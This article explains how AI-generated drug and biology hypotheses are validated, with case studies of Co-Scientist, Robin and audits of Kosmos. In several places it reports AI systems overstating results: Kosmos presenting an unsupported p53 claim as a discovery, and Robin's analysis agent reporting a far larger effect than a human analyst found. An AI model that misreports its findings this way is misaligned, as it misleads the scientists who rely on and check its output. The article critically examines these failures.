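# How AI-generated scientific hypotheses are validated before clinical or regulatory use

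## What it means to call an AI result a hypothesis

An AI-generated hypothesis is a testable claim that an AI system has proposed and that independent evidence has not yet confirmed. The claim may be that an existing drug will treat a disease it was not developed for (drug repurposing), that blocking a certain protein would slow a cancer, or that a particular mechanism explains how a disease begins. Most systems that now produce such claims use large language models, which are programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text. Developers connect these models to literature search, databases and analysis code.

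The practice predates AI models. In 1986, Don Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of blood flow in the fingers, by joining bodies of research that no publication had connected (King, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). AI has since increased the rate at which hypotheses are produced. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), AI agents make ideas abundant and fairly easy to produce, but refuting an idea is still slow because it takes physical and institutional work.

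People should treat AI outputs as hypotheses until qualified people have tested them against suitable evidence. *When AI Does Science* (2025), which evaluates an AI system called Kosmos on problems in radiation biology, describes Kosmos's outputs as "preliminary hypotheses rather than accepted results". Developers say much the same of their own products. Google DeepMind calls the top-scoring candidates from its AlphaEvolve system, in fields such as materials science, "leads, not final results".

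The label also sets a minimum standard. In *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, Cory-Wright describes a hypothesis as a claim precise enough to be tested and perhaps proved wrong. "This compound halves this marker in these cells" meets that standard, while "inflammation contributes to dementia" hardly does. Good prose doesn't make a claim more credible, because, as King points out, the probability that a model assigns to a string of words is not the probability that the words are true.

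Recent US government documents call the same technologies "Super Intelligence" (SI) because Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026 directed federal agencies to use that name instead of "artificial intelligence". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) explains this in a notice on its own change of wording from November 16.

### Evidence and authority

The principle treats two questions as one: how strong the evidence for an output is, and whether the output may take effect by itself or a person decides each case.

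How likely an AI output is to be correct does not determine whether it can take effect without a person's approval. Software that reads heart traces might agree with cardiologists 99 times in 100 and still change nothing until a doctor signs the report. This is decision support, output that informs a person who remains able and responsible to decide (US law has its own test for which clinical software counts). A robotic laboratory might pick its next compound without asking anyone, although the hypothesis under test is probably false. This is acceptable because an error wastes only one plate of cells. The laboratory has autonomous authority, because its output takes effect without a person deciding the individual case.

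King would set the degree of autonomy by demonstrated performance, uncertainty, reversibility and the consequences of error. Better data can change the first two but not the last two. The FDA's notion of model risk similarly combines a model's influence on a decision with the seriousness of a wrong decision. So nobody can call an output "validated" without naming a context of use, meaning the specific question the output should help to answer and the part it plays in the answer.

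Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, propose different remedies for the two problems. On evidence, they write that current AI systems, used in isolation, generate ideas but do not reliably falsify them, and they want scientific institutions to rebuild around verification. On authority, they want explicit authorization boundaries, audit trails and human checkpoints for any agent that can start a physical experiment. Such checkpoints can stop a dangerous synthesis, but they do not make the hypothesis behind it more likely to be true.

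Expert review, in which a qualified person assesses an output before use, establishes who is responsible for the decision. It also adds some evidence, since a pharmacologist may notice that the proposed dose would damage the liver. But a pharmacologist's finding no fault in a proposal does not show that the drug works.

"Validation" is also ambiguous. It can mean testing one claim (does this drug reduce scarring?) or testing a tool for a stated purpose (how often does this program classify variants in this gene correctly?). When a tool has been well tested, its known error rate applies to each new output. Systems that propose novel hypotheses seldom have a known error rate, so people have to test their claims one at a time.

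### From proposal to use

A drug proposed by an AI must pass through roughly seven steps before it reaches routine care, and each step tests something narrower than people generally assume.

Validation starts with a plausibility check. A person or another model checks whether the idea fits known biology, whether the cited papers exist, whether anyone has already tried it and whether a test is feasible. This takes little effort and removes a lot of nonsense, but it measures fit with existing belief. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) includes instructions for training a model to score hypotheses. Under "probability", the model scores how believable a hypothesis sounds, and the instructions add that a probable hypothesis should be intuitive. However, some true hypotheses are unintuitive. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*,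 Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe how Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry in 1982, which was impossible under the accepted theorem on periodic crystals. Colleagues stayed hostile for years, but he had discovered quasicrystals, and he received a Nobel Prize 29 years after the discovery.

The next step is a laboratory test, usually in vitro, meaning in cells or tissue outside a living body. A good test shows that the compound changes something measurable, compared with controls, at a known concentration. It does not show whether a tolerable dose would bring that concentration to the right organ, or whether the thing measured matters to a patient. Bisht and colleagues describe physical verification as slow, partial and itself in need of interpretation. That is why they find claims of autonomous discovery more credible in mathematics, where software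 can check a proof within seconds.

Replication tests whether an effect holds when others repeat the experiment. King distinguishes repeatability, which means getting the same result again with the same software and equipment, from reproducibility, which requires other sites, instruments, operators and materials. Fifty runs of the same assay by one robot show only repeatability. Even an effect that reproduces in every laboratory may still have been shown only in cultured cells.

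Animal studies and other nonclinical methods, such as engineered tissue, can reveal a drug's toxicity, how a body absorbs and clears it, and a sensible first dose for people. But species differ, and a disease that researchers induce in an animal only resembles the human disease. A favorable result therefore justifies little more than a cautious human trial.

Human trials come in phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, mainly to learn what dose they tolerate. Phase 2 looks for early signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients, usually too few to establish whether the drug works. Phase 3 typically assigns hundreds or thousands of patients at random to the drug or a comparison, so that a difference in outcome is probably due to the drug. Even phase 3 can miss a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, and its results may not apply to the kinds of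 people excluded from the trial. For a repurposed drug, data from earlier patients already exist, but they concern the old dose and the old disease.

A regulator next decides whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use. Approval means that the evidence met a legal standard, not that the drug is the best treatment available. The panels that write clinical guidelines compare the drug with the alternatives and recommend which patients should get it and when. Doctors still cannot tell from a guideline whether a particular patient will respond.

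The developers of these systems do not claim to have skipped the later steps of validation. In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's hypothesis-generating system, and Robin, a similar system from FutureHouse. According to Nature Asia, Robin's developers said its proposed therapies still needed preclinical and clinical testing.

Cory-Wright notes that no single procedure verifies every scientific claim, and that physics relies on mathematical consistency and reproducible experiments, while medicine may need clinical trials.

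### Why one positive test settles little

So many steps are necessary because every test makes errors and true proposals may be rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 proposals are true. A laboratory assay with a sensitivity of 80% passes 80% of the true proposals, which is 16. If its specificity is 90%, it rejects 90% of the false proposals and passes the remaining 98. Only 14% of the 114 proposals that pass are true, even though both error rates seem modest.

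| Stage | True proposals left | False proposals left | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| After one assay | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| After a second assay with independent errors | 12.8 | 9.8 | 57% |
| After a second assay that repeats half of the false passes | 12.8 | 51.6 | 20% |

The calculation is simpler in odds. A pass multiplies the odds that a proposal is true by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. The odds start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. One pass raises them to 8 to 49, and two passes raise them to 64 to 49, or the 57% in the table. A third would raise them to 512 to 49, about 91%, but the three passes together would discard nearly half of the true proposals.

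The factor of 8 applies a second time only if the second assay's errors are independent of the first's. Suppose both assays read a fluorescent signal, and 49 of the 98 false compounds pass the first because they glow. Those 49 will also pass the second. Even if the second assay rejects nearly all the other false compounds, only about 20% of the remaining proposals will be true.

The easiest second opinion to get on an AI model's output is another model's, but King considers review by another language model insufficient. He gives the same warning about human reviewers, whose judgement may correlate with the model's because both draw on the same literature. When their errors are correlated, their agreement is not independent confirmation. Bisht and colleagues gave hypothesis-generation tasks in two natural-science domains to 12 frontier models from four providers and found that the answers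 converged in meaning. The models might agree because they are right, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than 12 independent votes.

Human review can fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. The Medical Republic's *'Co-intelligence' approach urged as AI reshapes medical research* reports that researchers are concerned about this bias and about "cognitive surrender", in which people come to depend on AI output and do less critical evaluation of their own. King adds that people may grow less vigilant after a run of accurate outputs. A reviewer with this bias might approve 95% of true proposals and 90% of false ones, so approval would multiply the odds that a proposal is true by only about 1.06. If that review followed the first assay, the share of true proposals would rise from 14% to just under 15%.

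### Who should check, and when

Three positions recur in the debate, and part of the disagreement comes from their answering different questions.

One view is that experts should validate every AI output. For health research, PopHealth Analytics recommends critical review of all AI-generated outputs, defined boundaries for AI autonomy and human accountability throughout. The best argument for this view comes from Vivek Natarajan, one of the leads on Co-Scientist, who told Google DeepMind's interviewers that one invented claim buried in an output can invalidate all of it, and that catching it can take a scientist with deep expertise. Bisht and colleagues explain that a model may lack that expertise because published papers leave out the tacit craft of the laboratory and most of its failures, so a model trained on papers cannot learn from them. They cite a 2016 experiment in which a model trained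 on unpublished failed syntheses beat experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds. The result shows how valuable data on failures can be, but it also shows that a model given such data can outperform experts.

A second weakness of universal review is that adding a person does not always help. King cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Where the AI alone outperformed people, involving a person frequently lowered performance. The experiments did not test the review of drug hypotheses, so the finding may not transfer, but it does undercut the assumption that a human check can only help.

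A different view is that only the evidence matters, whatever the source. Few people say this outright, but a Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, comes close. Its *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* argues that discovery systems operate upstream of patient care and that their candidates must still pass rigorous clinical trials, but it doesn't call the source irrelevant. The reasoning is strong as far as it goes, because whether a drug works in a patient doesn't depend on who thought of it, and a good trial will usually show whether it works.

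But the source of a hypothesis does affect how to read a test result, at least until the evidence is overwhelming. If 200 of the 1,000 proposals had been true instead of 20, the same single assay would have passed 160 true ones and 80 false ones, so a proposal that passed would have had a 67% chance of being true. Those who think only evidence should count can fairly reply that a source's hit rate is itself evidence, but then someone has to measure it. The argument also depends on the later steps being compulsory. They are compulsory for a new drug that needs approval, but not for a drug already in pharmacies, which US doctors may generally prescribe for unapproved uses.

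King would allocate responsibility and authority according to competence demonstrated in a measured record, while keeping humans accountable. His best reason is that the right division of labour changes as programs improve. In chess, human judgement helped while programs were imperfect, but it can become neutral or harmful as the program gets stronger. He thinks a fixed rule requiring human approval for every action would risk slowing science without making it more reliable.

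Others have applied the idea to clinical care. Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner* reports that Bressman and colleagues proposed, in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025, licensing clinical AI somewhat as clinicians are licensed. The supervising clinician and the institution would remain liable for restricted or high-risk functions, and developers would become liable where a model had earned some autonomy in lower-risk work. In an exchange published by Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman calls on Congress to create an office to certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard.

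A meaningful track record is hard to build. If a system handles 300 cases without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100 at the usual 95% confidence level, and that estimate applies only to similar cases. Software that renews prescriptions can make enough checkable decisions to narrow that range fairly quickly, but when software proposes a new drug, a single phase 3 result may take ten years. Granting AI systems authority based on their track record therefore looks much more practical for routine, repeated decisions than for discovery.

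## How the drug proposals of Co-Scientist and Robin were tested

*Nature* published the papers on Co-Scientist and Robin on 19 May 2026. Each system proposed drugs for repurposing, and scientists then tested some of them on human cells. The experiments are documented in enough detail to trace individual drugs from a model's ranked list to a cell culture and to see which steps people carried out.

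### How Co-Scientist builds a ranked list

Co-Scientist uses Google's language model Gemini 2.0 to run several "agents", each with its own instructions and task. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language, with any constraints, and a Supervisor agent turns it into a plan and assigns the work (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*).

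The Generation agent searches the web for papers, summarises them and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate among experts. The Reflection agent then reviews each draft. It first does a quick check without web search and rejects drafts that are plainly flawed or already familiar. It reviews the remaining drafts with a literature search, and does a deeper check that breaks each hypothesis into its assumptions and assesses them separately. The search helps the agent recognise ideas that are not new. When the developers gave it ideas that were already in print, it scored their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

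The Ranking agent then runs a tournament scored with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Every new hypothesis starts at 1200 points, the model compares two hypotheses at a time, and the winner gains points. Under the standard Elo formula, a hypothesis with a 200-point lead wins about 76% of the time. An Evolution agent writes variants of the leading hypotheses, which also enter the tournament. A Proximity agent groups similar ideas, and a Meta-review agent collects recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round. The output therefore changes over a run without retraining the model.

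An Elo rating reflects which hypotheses Gemini picks over others. Ratings rose with computing time across 203 research goals, but Gottweis and colleagues note that the ratings were not checked against an independent ground truth. The agents' own reviews are weak evidence of correctness. On a dataset that the developers built, reviews scored a correct solution above an incorrect one with a probability of 0.521 without the Meta-review agent and 0.597 with it, where random guessing would give 0.5. In a small blinded comparison on 11 research goals, specialists ranked Co-Scientist first among four AI systems, with an average rank of 2.36, compared with the 2.5 expected if all four were equally good.

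### Five drugs for leukaemia

The Google team gave Co-Scientist 2,300 approved drugs and 34 cancer types, or 78,200 possible drug-cancer pairs. For acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer, the team passed the 30 top-ranked candidates to oncologists, who chose five: binimetinib, pacritinib, cerivastatin, pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate. The oncologists favoured drugs that act on several disease pathways and drugs with some existing laboratory evidence in AML.

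Researchers tested the drugs on four AML cell lines (MOLM-13, KG-1a, HL-60 and NOMO-1), chosen to cover different subtypes, and on a non-leukaemic blood cell line, TK6, as a control. They exposed the cells to a range of concentrations and repeated each experiment three times. They then calculated each drug's IC50, the concentration that halves cell growth, which is lower for more potent drugs.

Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin inhibited the leukaemia cells. Pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate had little or no effect on MOLM-13 cells at any concentration tested. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, gave the most striking result, with an IC50 as low as 2 nanomolar (nM) in every AML line except NOMO-1 and a much higher one in TK6. Cerivastatin shows that a past approval doesn't guarantee an acceptable safety record, because its manufacturer withdrew it in 2001 after patients died of muscle breakdown.

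Three hits from five drugs is a success rate of 60%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95%. If the true rate were 15%, five drugs would produce three or more hits about once in 40 attempts, and a true rate of 95% would produce three or fewer about as rarely. The interval is for drugs that Co-Scientist and the oncologists chose together. These experiments did not include the other 25 candidates, so nobody knows the hit rate of the system's own list.

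Without a comparison group of drugs, even a larger sample could not have shown whether Co-Scientist chose better than someone else would have. Such a group would consist of drugs that oncologists picked without the system, or drugs drawn at random, tested in the same assay. The paper's main text describes neither. The TK6 comparison shows only whether a drug harms leukaemia cells more than it harms one other kind of cell. Many drugs slow cancer cells in a dish at some concentration. If 40% of comparable drugs did so, five random picks would yield three or more hits about 32% of the time.

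Binimetinib had also already shown limited efficacy in a phase 2 trial in heavily pretreated people whose AML carried mutations in RAS genes. Co-Scientist instead proposed using the drug as a first treatment, without genetic testing, because it might make untreated disease more sensitive to chemotherapy. When the team later asked for a structured clinical analysis, the system identified frail, heavily pretreated patients as the niche for binimetinib, since the drug avoids a common interaction with antifungal medicines. Gottweis and colleagues count this analysis as a success, but these patients resemble those in whom the drug had shown limited efficacy, and the main text does not reconcile the analysis with the proposal for first-line use.

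### Leukaemia candidates without earlier evidence

For a harder test, the team then asked the system for drugs that nobody had repurposed for AML and that had no preclinical evidence in the disease. The system received no expert feedback while it worked, but experts reviewed its output and selected three candidates, nanvuranlat, KIRA6 and leflunomide. Only KIRA6, which blocks a stress-response protein called IRE1α, had a clear effect. One hit from three is compatible with a true hit rate from about 1% to 91%.

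| Cell line | IC50 of KIRA6 | Selectivity (IC50 in TK6 divided by IC50 in this line) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (AML) | 10 nM | 18 |
| NOMO-1 (AML) | 144 nM | 1.25 |
| HL-60 (AML) | 870 nM | 0.2 |
| MOLM-13 (AML) | 1,750 nM | 0.1 |
| TK6 (control) | 180 nM | 1 |

A selectivity above 1 means that KIRA6 harms the leukaemia cells at a lower concentration than it harms the control cells. Gottweis and colleagues stress the 18-fold gap in KG-1a and suggest that the drug may suit primitive, stem-like forms of AML, which is a reasonable hypothesis to take from one cell line. But in HL-60 and MOLM-13 the selectivity is below 1, so a dose high enough to halve the growth of the cancer cells would harm the control cells more. KIRA6 is also a laboratory compound, so it lacks the record of use in patients that makes repurposing attractive.

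Co-Scientist also proposed drug combinations, and the team tested seven of them in the MOLM-13 and KG-1a cell lines. They measured synergy in pairs with the combination index, d₁/D₁ + d₂/D₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the doses that together produce a given effect, and D₁ and D₂ are the doses at which each drug would produce it alone. A value below 1 indicates synergy. For example, if a third of each solo dose is enough, the index is 0.67. Most of the combinations were synergistic in MOLM-13, including JNJ-64619178 with selinexor, but the results in KG-1a were a mix of synergy and antagonism. Since the same combination can be synergistic in one cell line and antagonistic in another, doctors would need some way to tell which patients it is likely to help before using it.

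Gottweis and colleagues call the cell experiments a viability check that cannot replace preclinical and clinical assessment. They warn that a hypothesis with good reviews from oncologists and strong cell data may still fail in the body because of how the body absorbs and clears the drug, the drug's effects on other targets, the choice of patients, or resistance that arises in the tissue around the cancer.

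### Liver fibrosis

The researchers asked Co-Scientist for epigenetic targets in liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver. Epigenetic targets are proteins that control which genes are active by altering DNA's chemical marks or packaging. Experts selected three top-ranked hypotheses, and the system named drugs that act on those targets.

In the preprint *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Inchai and colleagues (2025) tested 14 drugs in hepatic organoids, small clusters of several human liver cell types grown in tiny wells. The organoids resemble a liver more closely than a single cell line does, but they lack a patient's blood supply and immune system. The researchers used a microscope to track scarring and toxicity over time. Two of the three drugs that Co-Scientist had recommended reduced fibrosis.

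The journal version, *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, raised the total to 25 drugs. Five showed significant anti-fibrotic activity: the two AI recommendations and three drugs that researchers had already characterised as anti-fibrotic. One of the AI recommendations was vorinostat, which the FDA has approved for a cancer. TGFβ, a signalling protein that drives scarring, changes the structure of chromatin, the material that packages DNA. Vorinostat reduced these structural changes by 91%, but this figure does not measure a reduction in scar tissue.

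The three known drugs make this experiment better controlled than the leukaemia one. They show that the organoids can detect an anti-fibrotic effect already seen elsewhere, and they provide a comparison for the new drugs. They are a poor test of whether the system chooses better than a specialist, because there was already evidence for them. A fair test would try untested drugs chosen by liver specialists in the same organoids, with far more than three drugs on each side. Even if two of three AI choices worked and all three human choices failed, a split that favourable to the AI would occur by chance one time in five.

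The organoid study and the Co-Scientist paper also share authors, among them Yuan Guan and Gary Peltz of Stanford and several of the Google developers. Such collaboration is normal for a first experiment, but an outside laboratory still needs to replicate the results.

### Robin and the ripasudil experiment

Unlike the systems in the leukaemia and liver studies, Robin includes an agent that analyses the experimental data and feeds the result into the next round of proposals. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (*Robin*, 2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, in which the centre of the retina slowly deteriorates. The retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina, normally engulfs and digests debris shed by the light-sensing cells. This process, called phagocytosis, declines with age, and more so in people with the disease.

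Robin started with only the disease's name. A search agent called Crow reviewed 151 papers, and Robin listed ten possible disease mechanisms with a laboratory assay for each. A language model compared the options in pairs and ranked increasing phagocytosis first. After a second search of about 400 papers, Robin proposed 30 existing drugs, and another agent, Falcon, wrote a long report on each.

The judge then compared 300 of the 435 possible pairs of drugs. Robin turned the results into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which gives each drug a strength s and sets the probability that drug 1 beats drug 2 at s₁/(s₁ + s₂). The developers had another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, write the judge's instructions based on how human experts had compared pairs of drug candidates. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten. The judge therefore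 largely reproduced the experts' preferences, which is useful for deciding which drugs to try first but does not show whether a drug works.

Human scientists tested the first five candidates in the laboratory on ARPE-19 cells, a long-lived line of retinal pigment cells. Robin had suggested feeding them fluorescently labelled fragments of light-sensing cells, the debris that retinal pigment cells clear in the eye. The scientists used *E. coli* pHrodo beads instead because those were available. The beads glow once they reach the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has swallowed. The cells spent an hour with the drug, or with the solvent alone as a control, and then three hours with the beads. A flow cytometer, which measures fluorescence cell by cell, recorded at least 4,000 events per well. The result shows that a drug makes these cells take up more beads, but the drug might affect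 the clearing of natural debris in an ageing eye differently.

Finch, Robin's analysis agent, wrote code to filter out debris and dead cells and to compare each drug with the control. Y-27632, a laboratory compound that inhibits the enzyme Rho kinase (ROCK), increased phagocytosis. To find out why, Robin recommended RNA sequencing, which measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. In cells treated with Y-27632, the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells, rose threefold (adjusted p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁸³).

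Such a small p-value makes it very unlikely that the difference between these cultures was noise, but it does not show whether *ABCA1* causes the increase in phagocytosis or matters in the disease. To find out, someone would have to block the gene and see whether the drug still worked. Ghareeb and colleagues say further work must also establish whether the changes are specific to Y-27632. Their abstract presents the sequencing as an explanation of how ripasudil works, but the cells sequenced in the preprint had been treated with Y-27632.

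Ripasudil came from the next round, in which people tested ten more drugs. It is another ROCK inhibitor, and doctors in Japan already use it for glaucoma. Finch's analysis found that phagocytosis was 7.5 times the control level, while a human scientist who analysed the same data found that it was 1.75 times that level. The scientist had subtracted background fluorescence and Finch had not, but Ghareeb and colleagues describe that background as minimal, so the subtraction doesn't obviously account for the gap.

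The human check therefore supported the direction of the effect but cast doubt on its size. It tested only the analysis, not the experiment itself, because both numbers came from the same wells. As a safeguard, Robin runs Finch up to ten times and looks for a consensus, which reduces the influence of random differences between runs but doesn't correct a mistake that every run makes.

The experiment also cannot establish that ripasudil is the stronger of the two ROCK inhibitors, because the scientists used the highest concentration they found in the literature for each drug, 100 micromolar for ripasudil and 20 micromolar for Y-27632. Ghareeb and colleagues accept that a definitive comparison needs other doses and longer exposure, but they also call ripasudil the most potent of the compounds tested. The 100 micromolar concentration may also be higher than a tolerable dose would produce at the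 back of a patient's eye.

The *Nature* version, *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery*, reports in vitro efficacy for ripasudil and a second compound, KL001. According to Ghareeb (2026), in *Robin*, it also includes validation in primary human retinal pigment cells, which come directly from donor tissue. This partly addresses the concern about relying on one long-lived cell line. The developers acknowledge that animal studies and human trials would still have to follow.

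### Which steps people performed

| Step | Co-Scientist, leukaemia | Robin, macular degeneration |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the disease | People | People |
| Propose and rank drugs | AI | AI, with a judge modelled on expert preferences |
| Choose the assay | People, using established protocols | AI, though people replaced the material the cells engulf |
| Decide what to test | Oncologists chose 5 of 30 | People took the top 5 of 30, then 10 more in a second round |
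| Run the experiments | People | People |
| Analyse the data | People, with statistical software | AI, with prompts from people; people also aligned the RNA data and checked results |

For Co-Scientist, an expert clinician spent less than an hour defining the AML goal and roughly three hours reviewing the output and selecting candidates. This saves time if the proposals are good, but the clinician's selection also influenced which drugs had a chance to succeed.

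Ghareeb and colleagues call Robin the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate" a new drug candidate in a loop with a laboratory. The table supports a narrower description, and elsewhere they call the approach semi-autonomous. For instance, Finch relied heavily on prompts written by specialists. Because Robin nearly always called its tools in the same order, the developers also replaced the free-running agent with a fixed sequence of steps. Both teams told Nature Asia that a scientist would always be in the loop.

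### How new the proposals were

Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses as largely straightforward, of the form "this drug will work for that". The references in the Robin preprint support this description, because they show that proposing a ROCK inhibitor for dry macular degeneration was a small step from earlier work. Other researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet macular degeneration, the form in which abnormal blood vessels grow. In 2021 Mao and Finnemann reported that inhibiting Rho kinase could restore phagocytosis in retinal pigment cells that lacked a key receptor. Robin's search also found a paper in which Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in poorly performing cells from human donors.

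Ghareeb and colleagues concede most of this. They claim to be first only in proposing ROCK inhibitors for the dry form because of the drugs' effect on phagocytosis, and they present the result as a synthesis of insights already in the literature. Their best argument is that even small inferences from known facts can go unmade for years. Researchers had characterised the cancer drug dabrafenib by 2010, but took another decade to find, through mass screening, that it protects hearing, even though this follows from the drug's known action. If many such connections remain to be found, software that finds them is valuable even if it isn't especially original. A small inference from good evidence is also more likely to be right than a large one, so ripasudil's modest novelty counts slightly in its favour as a candidate.

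The wording of both papers became more cautious before final publication. The Robin preprint described "a novel treatment", while the *Nature* abstract refers to "promising therapeutic candidates". The abstract still says that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for the disease. Silvia Finnemann, whose earlier work had pointed towards Rho kinase, is now a co-author of the paper, which adds expertise but not an outside check. The accepted manuscript on Co-Scientist described "three novel epigenetic modifiers" for liver fibrosis. The final text of *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* drops the word "novel" there, perhaps only because of house style.

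Co-Scientist rated its KIRA6 idea as moderately novel, because others had studied IRE1α in AML but not with this compound. Such ratings depend on which studies the system can find. Gottweis and colleagues say that it relies on open-access papers, so it may miss earlier work behind paywalls, and that it rarely finds negative results. It could therefore propose a drug as new when a laboratory has already tried and abandoned it.

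One experiment tested Co-Scientist on a question whose answer had not yet been published. A group at Imperial College London had worked out that certain mobile genetic elements spread between species of bacteria by attaching to the tails of different viruses. Given minimal background, Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days. This is better evidence of reasoning towards a correct idea than a match with a published paper would be. But the scientists who framed the question already knew the answer, and knowing which question has a good answer is a large part of a discovery.

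### Co-Scientist connected to a laboratory reactor

In August 2026, Google researchers reported on an extended Co-Scientist that uses experimental results to guide further work. Google was again studying its own system, so the study is not an independent replication. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, 2026) describes tests in materials science, biology and computer science.

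The team connected Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor for chemical vapour deposition, a process that grows thin films from reactive gases. Co-Scientist designed a route to MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials, that the researchers describe as safe. The reactor produced a layered material with important structural similarities to the intended MXene, but the team has not yet confirmed its atomic structure. Co-Scientist also adapted growth recipes to the laboratory's equipment within minutes, and three other materials, all semiconductors one layer thick, grew on the first attempt.

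The system predicted the patterns that engineered *E. coli* would form as they spread at different levels of a chemical trigger, and the predictions matched unpublished laboratory measurements. Like the Imperial College test, this one used data that the model could not have accessed.

Feedback from the reactor comes much faster than in the drug studies, because researchers can see within a single run whether a film grows. A model's output also has physical consequences in the reactor, so the safety of a proposed recipe matters before anyone knows whether it works. The headline results include no new drug candidate.

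## What audits of Kosmos and other systems found

Oncologists chose which of Co-Scientist's leukaemia candidates to test, but nobody tested the others, so the experiments cannot show whether the oncologists picked the better hypotheses. Studies of other systems address that question more directly. The experts in these studies did quite different things that are all called validation. Some judged whether a claim was plausible, some re-ran the analysis behind it, and a few tested it on data the system had not used to produce it.

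### Three hypotheses in radiation biology

Kosmos comes from Edison Scientific, whose researchers include several of Robin's developers. A scientist gives the system a dataset and a research objective. It runs cycles of data analysis and literature search for up to 12 hours and stores the results in a shared record that guides the next cycle. It then writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or analysis code. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers, which is too much for a reviewer to retrace line by line.

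In *When AI Does Science*, Humza Nusrat and Omar Nusrat gave Kosmos three problems in radiation biology and audited the hypotheses it produced. For each claim, they rebuilt the analysis and counted how often randomly chosen genes did as well as the ones Kosmos had named. This comparison is stricter than a standard significance test, which checks only whether a result differs from zero. The activity of many genes rises and falls together, so a gene can correlate with a cell's response to radiation without being specially connected to it.

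| Claim | Data | Result | Random genes or gene sets that did as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-damage-response genes predict the p53 response | 4 cell lines | Rank correlation −0.40 | 75.6% | Refuted |
| *OGT* predicts how strongly radiation represses a group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% | Not supported |
| *CDO1* predicts how strongly radiation activates a group of genes | The same 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% | Supported |
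| A 12-gene score predicts relapse of prostate cancer | 248 patients | Concordance index 0.613; hazard ratio 2.46 | 1.7% on the index; 37% on the hazard ratio | Ambiguous |

The p53 hypothesis was that the activity of DNA-damage-response genes in a cell line before irradiation would predict how strongly the cell line later switched on the targets of p53, a protein that stops damaged cells from dividing. The Nusrats averaged the activity of the five genes Kosmos specified and compared this score with the response of nine p53 targets six hours after irradiation. Cell lines with higher scores responded slightly less, and three-quarters of 10,000 random five-gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong.

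The sample was far too small to support the claim. Four cell lines have 24 possible rank orders, and 18 of them give a correlation of at least 0.40, positive or negative. Two give a perfect correlation, so even a perfect result would occur by chance 8% of the time and miss the usual 5% threshold for significance. The Nusrats call the hypothesis refuted, but four cell lines could hardly have settled it either way, and Kosmos was wrong to present it as a discovery.

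*OGT* and *CDO1* belonged to a single hypothesis about why some breast cancer cells react more strongly to radiation than others. *CDO1* held up because there were 16 cell lines, the correlation was strong and very few other genes matched it. *OGT* did no better than a typical gene. The Nusrats count one success, one ambiguous result and one failure among the three hypotheses, but that tally leaves out *OGT*, and with it included, one of four claims held up.

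Kosmos proposed the 12-gene score to predict how soon prostate cancer would return after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. The score's concordance index, the share of patient pairs in which the patient with the higher score relapses first, was 0.613. Guessing would give 0.5, so the score did modestly well, and it did better than about 98% of 5,000 random 12-gene sets. Each extra unit of the score multiplied the risk of relapse by 2.46 (the hazard ratio). A standard test gives this ratio a p-value of 0.007, but 37% of the random sets had an effect at least as large. The Nusrats suspect that the score mostly reflects how fast tumour cells divide, which many sets of genes would pick up.

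The hazard ratio and the concordance index may disagree because only the hazard ratio depends on the units of the score. A gene set whose average varies little between patients can have a large hazard ratio without predicting relapse any better. The Nusrats describe the score as a plain average and mention no rescaling, so the 12-gene score may deserve slightly more credit than they gave it.

An expert who had only read the hypotheses might well have ranked the p53 claim above the *CDO1* claim, which was the one that survived. DNA damage does activate p53, so the p53 claim had a persuasive mechanism, while the Nusrats write that *CDO1* is not one of the "usual suspects" in radiation response.

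Even *CDO1* needs to be tested on other cells, because the Nusrats acknowledge that they used the same datasets Kosmos had analysed. Suppose Kosmos had searched 20,000 genes for a good predictor. At a rate of 0.39%, about 78 of them would correlate as strongly as *CDO1*, and the search would be certain to find some. Comparing the chosen gene with random genes would then confirm only that the search had worked. The activated genes were also typical of basal-like breast cancers, so *CDO1* may just mark that subtype without affecting the response to radiation.

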